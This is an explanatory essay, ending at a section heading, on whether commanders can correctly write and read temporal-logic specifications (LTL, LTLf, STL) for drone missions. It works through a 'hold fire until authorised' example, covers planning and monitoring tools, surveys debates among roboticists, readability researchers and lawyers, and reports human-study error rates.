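# Whether commanders can correctly write and read temporal-logic mission specifications

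## What a temporal-logic mission specification is and how a machine uses it

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen, what must never happen, and in what order events must occur. Computer scientists introduced it to specify and check the behaviour of programs, and roboticists later adopted it to give missions and limits to robots and drones. A person writes the mission as a formula. Software then computes a plan that satisfies the formula, checks an existing plan against it, or monitors the vehicle as it carries out the plan.

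Temporal-logic formulas appeal to anyone who must answer for an armed drone because each formula has one exact meaning. The definitions of a few symbols determine that meaning, regardless of what the author intended. Any scheme to control weapons with such formulas therefore depends on whether military commanders could write them correctly and see what a given formula permits. The definitions are short enough to give in full.

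### The language

Temporal-logic formulas are built from propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the drone is inside the restricted zone". A trace is one possible course of events, written as a list of the propositions true at each step. A specification is the formula or set of formulas a mission must satisfy, and all it does is divide the possible traces into those it allows and those it forbids. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which roboticists have widely adopted, traces are infinite.

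LTL has the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and four temporal operators:

| Formula | Holds at step i when |
| --- | --- |
| G x ("always") | x is true at step i and at every later step |
| F x ("eventually") | x is true at step i or at some later step |
| X x ("next") | x is true at step i + 1 |
| x U y ("until") | y is true at some step j, with j no earlier than i, and x is true at every step from i up to but not including j |

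In their survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) take next and until as basic and derive the other two operators from them. F x is "true until x", and G x is "not eventually not x". They also point out that engineers differ on what counts as a step. It can be any change in the truth of some proposition, the robot's entry into a new cell of its map, or the tick of a clock. The meaning of "next" depends on which convention is used.

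The until operator settles two things that the English word leaves open. The formula x U y is false if y never happens, however long x holds. And x has to hold only before y comes true, after which x can be true or false. Weak until, written x W y, doesn't require y to happen. It is true if either x U y holds or x holds for ever. Karaman (2008), in *Formal Approaches to Mission Planning using Temporal Logics*, a talk on planning for teams of drones, reads weak until as "unless".

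Most useful missions nest these operators. GF p means that p keeps recurring forever, which suits a patrol, and G(p implies F q) means that every request p eventually gets a response q. A nested formula can also allow behavior that its English version seems to rule out. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu (2014), in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, write "visit waypoint 1, then 2, then 3" as F(w1 and F(w2 and F w3)), and warn that a drone flying 2, 1, 2, 3 satisfies it, because the formula doesn't forbid early visits. An operator who wants a strict order has to add until clauses that keep the drone away from waypoint 2 until it has visited 1, and away from 3 until it has visited both 1 and 2.

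LTLf uses the same symbols as LTL but interprets them over a trace that ends. "Always" covers the remaining steps, "eventually" has to come true by the last step, and "next" fails at the last step because no step follows it. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets the two groups of definitions side by side. Some formulas mean something very different in LTLf. GF p ("always eventually p"), which describes an endless patrol in LTL, requires only that p hold at the last step of a finite trace. At that step, "eventually p" is true only if p holds then, and p holding then also satisfies "eventually p" at every earlier step. If a drone lands after an hour, the formula therefore requires only one visit, at the last step, whereas in LTL it requires infinitely many.

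Signal temporal logic (STL), by contrast, adds detail. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced it for measured quantities that vary continuously. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, such as "distance to the village is at least 500 metres", and its operators carry time windows, so F with the window [0, 600] means "within 600 seconds". A score called robustness measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates an STL formula. For "always at least 500 metres away", the score is the worst margin over the whole flight, so it is +20 if the drone's closest distance was 520 metres and −20 if it was 480.

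### One order, three formulas

Take the order "hold fire until authorised". Let r mean "a weapon is released" and let a mean "authorisation is in force". At least three formulas look like fair renderings:

- (not r) U a: no release before authorisation, and authorisation must come at some point.
- (not r) W a: no release before authorisation, which may never come.
- G(r implies a): at every step, a release requires authorisation at that same step.

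Three short traces show how they differ. In the first, nothing happens. In the second, authorisation is in force only at the first step, and a weapon is released two steps later. In the third, authorisation and release both occur at the second step.

| Trace | (not r) U a | (not r) W a | G(r implies a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing ever happens | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| a at step 1 only, r at step 3 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
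| a and r together at step 2 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The first row surprises people who read "until" as ordinary English. The drone never releases a weapon, yet the mission fails under strong until because authorisation never arrives. The second row is the dangerous one because both until formulas accept a release made after authority has lapsed. They accept it because a is true at the first step, which leaves no earlier steps on which to check "not r", and later steps do not matter. Only G(r implies a) forbids that release.

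Weak until is the loosest of the three. Any trace that satisfies strong until satisfies it by definition. Any trace that satisfies G(r implies a) also satisfies it, because either no release ever happens and "not r" holds forever, or the first release coincides with authorisation. A commander who wants authority to lapse but gets weak until therefore loses a protection, without any new restriction that would make the difference noticeable.

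Which of the three is correct depends on what the order means and how a is defined. If the order means that a single clearance permits fire for the rest of the mission, weak until fits and G(r implies a) is too strict. If a means "authorisation is in force", which is a lasting state, G(r implies a) is sensible. If a means "the authorisation message arrives", which is an event that lasts one step, the same formula allows a release only at the step when the message arrives. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) uses the second kind of proposition, that a drone "receives the attack command", in a case study where three drones attack one target under ground control.

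The definition of until also varies between authors. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, require the first condition to hold at the switching step as well. Under their definition the third trace violates both until formulas, since "not r" is false at the step where a becomes true. Their until also checks the first condition only from the opening of the time window. If the window runs from step 10 to step 60, a release at step 5 would not count as a violation, whereas it would for Tumova and colleagues, who check from the start. The survey's true-or-false definition of STL's until leaves out the switching step but its robustness score includes it, so the third trace satisfies the formula under the definition and still gets a negative score. Specialists can handle these differences by looking up the definition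 in use, but an officer reading "until" on a screen would have no reason to suspect that the word has a technical definition.

### What a machine does with a formula

Synthesis turns a formula into a plan. Tumova and colleagues describe the classical method for LTL in four steps. Software first translates the formula into an automaton, a small device that reads a trace one step at a time and moves between a few states. The automaton for (not r) U a needs only two states, "waiting" and "done". It stays in "waiting" while neither a nor r is true. When a is true, it moves to "done" and stays there whatever follows. If r is true without a while the automaton is in "waiting", it has no move and rejects the trace. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if the trace passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Strong and weak until use the same automaton, except that only "done" is accepting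 for strong until, while "waiting" is also accepting for weak until.

Second, the software combines the automaton with a map, which is a graph of the drone's positions and possible moves. Each node of the combined graph pairs a position with an automaton state. Third, the software searches for a path that leads into a loop containing an accepting state. Fourth, it reads the drone's actions off that path to produce a plan, in which the drone flies the path and then repeats the loop for ever. If no such path exists, no plan can satisfy the formula on that map. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though in practice it is usually much smaller than this worst case.

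In this simple version, the planner chooses everything that happens, but a person gives or withholds authorisation. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) uses a form of synthesis that handles this. The engineer divides actions into those the controller commands and those it does not, and the controller may never block the second kind. A problem is "realizable" if some controller meets the specification under that restriction. With strong until, the hold-fire order is unrealizable unless the model of the environment guarantees that authorisation will come, because the person might never give it. The other two formulas are trivially realizable because a drone that never fires satisfies both.

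A modelling choice can hide the problem. Suppose an engineer defines a as true inside a zone where a standing authorisation applies. The planner can then make a true by routing the aircraft into the zone. Strong until requires a to become true eventually, so the plan has to include flying there, even though the commander thought of authorisation as a limit.

For STL, software usually encodes the formula and the drone's motion as constraints and uses optimisation to search for the trajectory with the highest robustness. Smith and Leahy tested one such encoding on 720 randomly generated problems for robot teams. The commercial solver Gurobi, the most successful of the three they compared, found a plan for 154, established that 541 had none, and ran out of time on 25. Because the formulas were random, these proportions are a poor guide to real missions, but having no feasible plan is an ordinary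 outcome, and somebody then has to decide what to do. Tumova and colleagues list options from the literature, including revising the specification until it becomes feasible and searching for the plan that violates it least. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a language model translates an instruction in ordinary language into an STL formula. If no trajectory satisfies the formula, feedback from the solver guides a revision that may relax some task objectives, so the drone may follow a different formula from the one people first looked at.

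In model checking, a program takes a formula and a finite model of an existing plan or system, and explores every course of events the model allows. It reports whether all of them satisfy the formula and, if one does not, returns that trace as a counterexample. Humphrey and colleagues use this for planning by giving the checker the negation of the mission, so that a counterexample is a course of events that fulfils the mission. With four drones on a five-by-five grid, and four rules that each barred one pair of drones from sharing a position, one algorithm took 492 seconds to find a plan and another took 0.28 seconds.

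Runtime monitoring checks events or measurements against a formula during the mission. Maler and Nickovic generate the monitors automatically from formulas. A monitor for G(r implies a) can raise an alarm at the first release without authority. A monitor for (not r) U a reaches "done" at the first step of the second trace, so it does not flag the unauthorised release two steps later. In the first trace it never reaches a verdict, because the trace has no end and authorisation might still come.

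### Verification, validation and the human part

All three techniques compare behaviour with a formula. They don't take the author's intention as an input, so they cannot check whether the formula matches it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who ran the first study of how people misunderstand LTL, write that if a user misunderstands a property, "there are no safeguards". Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. Verification is checking that a system satisfies its specification, which machines do well. Validation is checking that the specification expresses what its author wants, and it requires somebody who knows what that is.

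The planner and checker provide some safeguard against a formula that forbids too much. Usually the planner finds no plan, or the checker rejects a plan that everybody thought was fine, and someone investigates. If a formula permits too much, the planner still produces plans, the plans pass the checks, and the monitor raises no alarm, so nothing signals the error. For weapons, permitting too much is clearly the worse error.

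Karaman's talk contains what looks like an example of a formula that doesn't match its English objective. One slide lists mission objectives in English, including "Do not service T3 unless T2 is serviced", where T2 and T3 are targets. Elsewhere in the talk, Karaman explains that this construction means the second thing should come first, so T2 should precede T3. The formula on the slide requires the reverse, that T2 stay unserviced until a vehicle services T3. For a slightly changed version of the scenario, the planner then produced a schedule with T3 at 0.4 hours and T2 at 0.6, which satisfies the formula but contradicts the sentence. The slide doesn't show which order Karaman intended, and the planner received only the formula.

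A smaller case appears in the survey by Tumova and colleagues, whose example mission tells a robot to avoid a floor coated in epoxy. The survey writes this as "not G epoxy", which by the definitions requires only that the robot not stay on the epoxy forever. The formula for avoiding it is "G not epoxy". Two cases don't show how often such mistakes happen, but both come from people who work on these logics professionally.

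Validation also depends on the plan's surroundings. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier project by Webster and colleagues that model-checked an unmanned aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air. The rules are about 15,000 words long, and the project formalised three passages. One of them, that an aircraft shall not taxi on certain areas "without permission", has the same form as the hold-fire order. The result holds only if the formulas match the intended meaning of the rules and the model matches the real aircraft, as Sogokon and colleagues observe, and model checking does not establish either condition.

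People have at least three distinct tasks. One is writing, or turning an intention into a formula, as in choosing among the three versions of "hold fire". Another is reading, or working out correctly what a formula means, as in seeing that (not r) U a places no limit on releases once a has been true. A third is checking whether a given trace satisfies a formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested all three separately.

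Judging whether a specification permits a bad outcome is harder than any of these, because the reader isn't given a trace to check. They have to imagine one that should have been forbidden, among the infinitely many the specification allows. For the until formulas, that means thinking of an authorisation that lapses. Software can run this search if someone first states the bad outcome formally, here F(r and not a), "at some point a release happens without authorisation in force". But that formula is the negation of G(r implies a), so a person who can write it has already found the formula that was missing from the specification.

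### Missions for military drones

Military missions appeared early in this research. In a 2008 talk, Karaman planned strikes that had to destroy target 3 and either target 1 or target 2, with surface-to-air missile sites guarding targets 1 and 2 and some vehicles more vulnerable than others. He used weak until to express "this vehicle stays away until the missile site is gone". In 2014, Humphrey, then at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and colleagues published a table of standard patterns for drone missions. Their "avoidance" pattern, which keeps q from happening before p, uses strong until. A trace in which nothing ever happens satisfies "hold fire until authorised" under weak until but violates it under strong until.

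The Air Force paper concerns intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and involves no weapons. In its scenario, one operator uses several drones to watch a road network while keeping them out of restricted zones, and the paper tests its planners on benchmark problems of that kind. *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a case study by Lu Feng with Humphrey and Topcu for the PRISM model checker, models the operator as a source of uncertainty that the drone's controller has to allow for. *Specification and Planning of UAV Missions*, by Karaman, Rasmussen and colleagues (2009), used process algebra, another formal language, instead of temporal logic for the same purpose.

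The newer work is larger in scale but no closer to use in a command post. Smith and Leahy's 2026 paper is marked "Distribution Statement A", which the US defence establishment puts on material cleared for public release, and its experiments are computer benchmarks. In *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications*, Rastgoftar (2026) specifies security surveillance by a drone team as seven requirements in a time-bounded LTL, all of which must hold, and tests it in simulation. The 2025 case study of three drones attacking a target is a model-checking exercise.

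*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-military test in which one operator supervised 40 simulated robots in a chemical-plant emergency. LTL formulas encoded the mission goals and operating rules. In an 11-minute run, the operator made 140 inputs, mostly to identify or verify things the robots had detected, and the system met all its ordering constraints. This is a strong verification result, but it doesn't show whether the constraints were the ones the operator would have wanted.

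In these projects, researchers or software produce the formulas, and an operator confirms, guides or supervises. No armed force described in the open literature has its commanders write missions in temporal logic, although classified practice could differ. Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether commanders could do so. Karaman called LTL "remarkably close to natural language", and Karaman and Frazzoli said their planner let an operator state complex objectives in LTL "in a very natural manner". Humphrey and colleagues assumed in 2014 that drone operators would not know LTL, and they knew of no comprehensive human study of whether temporal logics are usable for mission planning.

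## Four views on whether commanders can control force through formal specifications

Karaman and Frazzoli hoped operators would write LTL themselves, while Humphrey and colleagues expected software to write it for them. Two other views now compete with these. Some researchers who study how people read formulas want their colleagues to stop calling them readable, and many lawyers and military institutions place most of the control over a weapon outside any formula. Few of these people were writing about commanders and temporal logic together. The roboticists were thinking of kitchens and self-driving cars, and the lawyers seldom mention temporal logic, so applying their arguments to an officer's order is usually an inference.

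### Formulas state limits on force better than prose

The robotics version of this argument compares formulas with hand-designed reward functions. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and its designers have to invent a reward function that approximates what they want. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, point out that such functions are hard to write for complex tasks, and that a learning system can exploit a faulty one. They start from a temporal-logic formula instead. Software turns the formula into an automaton and computes the reward from the automaton's current state, so anyone who wants to know why the robot earns a reward can look up which part of the task it is on.

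In their demonstration, two robots cook and serve hot dogs. A robot must eventually serve, but not until it detects both a hot dog and a customer. A separate knowledge base in the same language holds general facts, such as that a gripper can't be open and closed at once, and the software adds them to each new task. An armed force could presumably do the same with standing restrictions, writing them once and attaching them to every mission.

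Li and colleagues claim that their language makes rewards interpretable and robots safer. By interpretable, they mean that people can easily understand what the reward represents and know how to improve it. They expect this to bring the system's objective closer to what people intend, and they describe the language as "very similar to plain English". For safety, the formula explicitly specifies the forbidden behaviour, and a filter called a control barrier function makes the smallest correction to the robot's movements that will prevent it.

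Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, explain more fully why formulas should be readable. Their software learns LTLf formulas from examples of behaviour, and they state as a premise that LTL is more interpretable than automata or other formal languages. A formula declares what should hold and is built from smaller parts, as a sentence is. With English words in place of the symbols, it reads "Always have-key" or "Eventually at-home". An automaton for the same behaviour often has too many states and transitions for a person to follow. Camacho and McIlraith also mention that non-experts widely use LTL to specify software, though they say this supports the premise only "in small measure".

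Other papers make the same claim for related languages. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses STL to describe how a self-driving car fails, on the grounds that STL has a natural-language description "that is easily understood". *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning* (Lequen, 2024) calls formulas in a richer temporal logic "human-readable".

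Formal specifications appeal to militaries because a planner can obey them exactly. Karaman, for example, writes the order never to engage a surface-to-air missile site as G(not SAMSite), which is also shorter than the English. A prose order, by contrast, needs interpretation, and two staffs may interpret it differently.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying the idea to actual orders, though it uses deterministic rules, not specifically temporal logic. In the proposal, a planner drafts the mission plan in the usual operation-order format and adds programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a rule that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer reviews the rules. A commander's approval of the plan puts the rules into force and records the commander as the person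 who set the system's scope. A software gate then allows each act, refuses it, or refers it to a named commander.

Their best argument concerns a drone that has lost its link. No one can recall it or change its orders, so any limits must already be on board in a form a machine can apply. Blycha and colleagues propose that the plan specify the area, the period and the classes of target, and that authority lapse at those limits without any signal from headquarters. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. *Policy Cards* (2025) applies a similar idea to a planning assistant for coalition drones. Its machine-readable rules prohibit autonomous use of weapons and require the assistant to refer target designations to a higher authority.

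For a commander, the weak point in this case is readability. Camacho and McIlraith compare formulas with automata, but a formula can be much easier to read than an automaton and still be too hard for the officer who signs it. Their English examples contain one operator each, whereas the trouble with "hold fire until authorised" came from "until". The hot-dog rule has the same problem. Read literally, it stops limiting the robot once a hot dog and a customer have appeared together, so the robot could later serve when no one is at the counter.

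### Claims of readability should wait for tests

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) question claims made in works including those by Li and colleagues and by Camacho and McIlraith. They don't dispute that formulas are precise, but they object that roboticists infer from the defined meaning of each symbol that a person can tell what the whole formula allows.

They quote a formula from the literature as a simple case. Translated roughly into English, it requires that either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491 and the speed along y stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y drops below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. The translation is faithful and every term has a meaning, but a reader still has to work out which movements satisfy the formula and whether any would be a disaster. Specifications for real operations would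 be longer, with several vehicles and deeper nesting.

Siu and colleagues also observe that the researchers who wrote the formulas in such papers usually wrote the English versions too, by hand and case by case. This shows that an expert can explain a formula, but not that anyone else could have read it. Among the papers they surveyed that claimed interpretability, none had tested the claim with outside readers. They "strongly recommend" that the field stop making the broad claim for now, and they find little support even for the narrower assumption that trained people can validate systems by reading formulas.

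*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a 2024 follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, compares calling a method "interpretable" without evidence to calling it "accurate" without accuracy figures. The paper is about validation, in which the reader has to predict a system's behaviour and find cases where it meets its requirements but violates the intent behind them. This demands more than recognising symbols or paraphrasing a formula. The paper cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in carrying them out. If she is right, even a planner that follows its specification perfectly does not address the main cause of these accidents.

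This claim is about the burden of proof and is narrower than "commanders cannot read formulas". Siu and colleagues accept that experts in a language and a system can probably interpret such formulas to some degree. They don't apply their findings directly to real operations, where people would have different training, know how reliable the system usually is, and face worse consequences for a mistake. They also think better training might help. Courses in formal methods mostly teach people to write specifications, and they suggest borrowing from auditing, quality assurance and law, whose practitioners look for ways rules get broken.

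The two papers are not independent, since Siu worked on both and both come from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory under the same US Air Force contract. That at least means the objection comes from defence researchers with no obvious interest in keeping formal methods out of their field.

### Users need not handle formulas at all

A third group accepts much of this criticism but concludes that if people are bad at formulas, software should handle them and people should work with something they understand.

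Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. They consider developers who ask a language model for a formula or another small piece of formal text. A person has to check the result because the request may be unclear, the developer may not fully understand the formal language, and the model may repeat common human misconceptions. They want this check to be "both meaningful and moderate", so that it catches real errors without wearing the user out. Their tool, PICK, produces several candidate formulas, finds concrete scenarios that some candidates accept and others reject, and asks the user to rate those scenarios.

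The hold-fire order shows why this is attractive. Choosing between weak until and G(r implies a) takes some knowledge of logic. A distinguishing trace instead asks the officer whether the drone was allowed to fire after authorisation had been in force for one step and then lapsed. An officer who has never seen a formula can answer that, and the question may reveal that the order was ambiguous. Shriram Krishnamurthi, one of PICK's designers, also worked on the first study of how people misunderstand LTL, so this proposal comes partly from the same research that troubles the sceptics.

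Other toolmakers keep a written rule but change its form. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses SLEEC rules, a notation for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, in a syntax meant to be "closer to natural language". A rule has the form IF condition THEN obligation. A designer can add a delay, or a deadline with a fallback for when the system misses it. An armed drone might have the rule "IF authorisation lapses THEN abort the attack WITHIN 5 seconds OTHERWISE disarm the weapon". A designer can also limit a rule to a scope, such as a hospital or night-time operation. Scopes keep a large rulebook manageable, but a reader who overlooks one will wrongly think the rule's protection applies everywhere.

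Pant, Quaye and colleagues (2019), in *Fly-by-Logic*, go further and put a simple user interface between the operator and the logic. The operator specifies a mission with time limits for a fleet of drones. The tool translates it into STL and computes a plan that satisfies the translation by construction, so the operator gets the guarantees of formal planning without writing the formula.

The views of tool supporters and readability critics overlap considerably. Siu and colleagues propose letting people choose among several specifications instead of approving a single one, and showing them example behaviour next to a formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software generate the trajectories that satisfy an STL formula by the smallest margin, since these are likely to be the edge cases a person should check. Neither group would exempt such tools from testing, and Siu and colleagues warn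 that translating between logic and natural language has its own pitfalls.

In effect, a tool moves the error to where the user may be less likely to look. If an interface turns "until" into strong until, the operator sees a sensible English sentence but the drone follows a different rule. PICK handles this better than a plain translator because the user judges behaviour. But it generates scenarios from differences between candidates, so no scenario targets a mistake that every candidate shares. The user can notice such a mistake only if a scenario generated for another reason happens to reveal it.

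### Most of the control lies outside the formula

Humanitarian lawyers and defence institutions usually start from the decision to attack. The law requires an attacker to distinguish military objectives from civilians, to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. A formula can state these duties but doesn't help much in meeting them. For example, if r means "a weapon is released at the target" and m means "the target is a military objective", the formula G(r implies m) forbids every release against anything else. It is correct, and most people could learn to read it in a minute. On this view, the other three groups are arguing about the easy part, because all the difficulty lies in deciding whether m is true, which a sensor, a classifier or a person has to do at each step.

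In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman, writing from the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that following laws and other abstract rules demands far more than people realise. He names three difficulties: rules are of very different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them takes what he calls global reasoning. The rule "Do not attack anyone who has surrendered" illustrates the last two, because raised hands may signal surrender in one place and something else in another, and almost any fact about the scene could bear on whether someone has surrendered. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses mathematics to challenge the idea of coded rules of conduct. It constructs variants of the trolley problem in which an autonomous device provably cannot meet the standards set for it, starting with plainly contradictory goals and moving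 to less obvious conflicts. The argument shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common in war.

People who agree that a human must keep control can still disagree about how. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) takes a strict position. Its *Working Paper #2* (2018) proposes a treaty under which states could prove after any attack that a person had directly controlled it, with the human "in the loop" and not merely "on the loop". Inspectors could hardly ever verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, so the treaty would rely on tamper-proof records of each engagement. If a person must directly control every attack, a specification can restrict that person's choices but can't replace the person.

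Governments have adopted looser wording. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that states meeting under a UN weapons convention agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on force "must be retained". US policy, as Blycha and colleagues report it, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Australia's requires an identifiable officer to answer for each AI-enabled function, with layers of legal review and decisions on deployment and use. A specification could be one of those layers, but nothing in the wording makes it the main one.

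Some writers in this camp place control in doctrine or in testing. CISAC's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* recommends rules of engagement because they are concrete "yet flexible". A formula has one exact meaning and so lacks that flexibility, which is a reason for caution about coding rules of engagement. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* looks at US weapons review, which examines whether a system can be shown to behave predictably. It treats the software's runtime safeguards and verification records as central to that assessment, and on that point it is closer to the roboticists than to ICRAC.

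The hardest case for this camp is again the drone out of contact. No human can then judge the attack as it happens, so any judgement that governs the weapon must have been made earlier and written down in some form. A state can ban attacks under those conditions. If it allows them, the accuracy of the written limits matters a great deal, however good the training and doctrine are.

### The questions that divide them

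Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, the first four of them largely open to experiment.

1. How common are errors in writing and reading formulas, and how serious? Those who trust commanders with formulas need errors to be rare, or at least to be of the kind that makes a planner fail visibly.
2. Does training remove them? If a short course is enough, mistakes by beginners say little about officers who would take one. Siu and colleagues suspect that the usual courses teach the wrong skill, and officers might need practice at finding loopholes.
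3. Do tools or language models avoid the errors, or do they make them on the user's behalf? Hiding the notation helps only if the translation is more reliable than the person it replaces, or if someone can catch its mistakes.
4. Can judging examples replace reading? A specification governs infinitely many courses of events and a commander will look at perhaps a dozen. Prasad and colleagues bet that software can choose the dozen well.
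5. Does control require understanding? Evidence about error rates can inform this question but can't settle it, because it is partly about law and responsibility. ICRAC would want a person directing each attack however good the specification was. Under Blycha and colleagues' scheme, the officer's recorded approval fixes who set the system's scope, and an officer can approve a rule without seeing everything it permits.

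## How often people write and read single formulas wrongly, and which errors they make

Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies of students and researchers, which have three authors in common. The first, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), grew out of a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed it, though the audience had some knowledge of LTL. Two listeners did notice it and wondered how common such mistakes were, which led to the study.

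The study's participants were students and researchers, who answered questions about coloured lights and a robotic locomotive. The fire-control examples below apply their errors to military orders. The study did not measure whether officers make the same errors, so this is an inference.

### The 2022 tests

Greenman and colleagues ran their study in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course at a private US university wrote questions for one another in an online quiz. The quiz software favoured questions that drew disagreement, which helps reveal confusions that experts no longer notice. The researchers used the nearly 1,800 answers to list suspected misconceptions and choose questions for the later rounds.

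The published error rates come from those later rounds. Fifty-seven students from the next year's course took the second round, after four lectures, a lab and two assignments. Twenty-nine researchers with some experience of LTL took the third, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. In the fourth, 11 students answered over video and explained their reasoning aloud, to help distinguish misconceptions from slips.

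Separate questions tested whether participants could write formulas, read them and check traces against them. In a typical writing question, participants had to write a formula for "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row". Each trace had four steps plus a fifth that repeated forever. Students answered five writing questions, five reading questions and nine trace questions. The researchers who took part were unpaid volunteers, so each got only nine questions, drawn at random, two of which involved writing.

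Software checked whether each formula the students wrote was logically equivalent to the correct one, so unusual phrasings could still count as right. Two authors then sorted the wrong answers by likely misconception, using a code book they revised 18 times. In a final check, they separately labelled the same 28 formulas and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them labelled the remaining formulas, and the other spot-checked the labels.

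| Group | Written formulas wrong | Formulas read wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students | 47% of 285 | 23% of 285 |
| 29 researchers | 28% of 58 | 15% of 87 |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% of 55 | 24% of 55 |

People made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them, but the reading figures probably understate the errors. Someone can translate "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" without knowing whether Green ever has to come on, and a grader would find no error. Greenman and colleagues added the trace questions for this reason. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, were confused about whether Green has to come on.

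The writing figures also need some adjustment. Eighteen of the second-round formulas were correct for a reasonable reading that the examiners hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that Blue is on at some time, or that it changes from off to on. The researchers then reworded the questions, and such answers appeared once in the third round and never in the fourth. The fourth-round error rate was still 47%, so loose wording can't be the main explanation for the errors. Some correct answers also reflected misconceptions. The formula "(x U y) and F y" is right wherever "x U y" is right, but someone who adds "F y" probably thinks that "until" doesn't already require y to happen. Greenman and colleagues found some of these misconceptions in spot checks but didn't count them.

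All the students came from one instructor's course at one university, and in the second round they got full credit for any honest attempt. They had no particular system in mind and, officially, no solver to check their formulas. Working engineers would have both and might catch some of these errors. But every question was a single short sentence, and a mission order is longer. The 28% figure for researchers is a rough estimate because it is based on only about 16 wrong formulas.

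### Beginners, trained students and specialists

Greenman and colleagues published a follow-up in 2024 with over 3,000 answers in five data sets. Three come from a test that contrasts LTL with LTLf. Two successive classes at a UK university took this test, as did attendees of a specialist symposium on LTLf in artificial intelligence. The other two come from a US embedded systems course, where students new to temporal logic took one LTL test before their lecture on it and another afterwards.

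| Group | People | Written formulas wrong | Formulas read wrongly | Traces judged wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| Symposium attendees | 24 | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| US beginners, before the lecture | 31 | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| US beginners, after the lecture | 24 | 63% | 39% | 20% |

Greenman and colleagues warn against concluding from these scores that the specialists did worse than the UK students, because the groups answered different sets of questions under different conditions. The UK students did the test as homework after lectures on both logics, and had already worked through the 2022 test, on which the 2023 class scored 92%. The specialists at the symposium got no explanation of LTLf, had 15 minutes during the first day, and answered a random selection of questions that included only two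 writing questions. Ten finished in time, and six sent in their answers after the event and may have been attendees' colleagues. Only 11 of the 24 said they knew LTLf in particular.

The two US figures don't cleanly measure the effect of a lecture either, because the tests differed. The first had two writing questions and deliberately avoided "until" in its translation questions. The second had five harder writing questions, so the fall from 66% to 63% may hide an improvement. The finite-trace groups' translation questions asked for one answer in LTL and another in LTLf, so one misunderstanding could count as two errors.

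In all five data sets, people made the most errors when writing formulas and the fewest when judging traces. Writing was also harder than reading in every later round of the 2022 study. I put more weight on this order than on any single percentage because it held across different countries, courses, notations and levels of expertise.

People seem to make more errors with longer rules. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) asked students in Vienna to formalise rules about lending, surgery and building work. One rule required a certified renovator to be present during any cleaning once someone had identified lead contamination. The students worked on paper for up to 90 minutes, with notes, and three experts graded how much of each rule's meaning the formulas captured. The average was 28% for 49 bachelor's students using LTL and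 31% for 21 master's students. The 20 LTL users from the two courses who had at least a year of industrial experience also averaged 31%.

These marks include partial credit, so an average of 31% doesn't mean that 31% of the formulas were right, and it shouldn't be compared with the error rates above. The students had also prepared mainly from a handout they received a week earlier. But in the master's course, students in the LTL group agreed in 46% of their replies that the formula they had just written was correct.

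### The main misconceptions, applied to fire control

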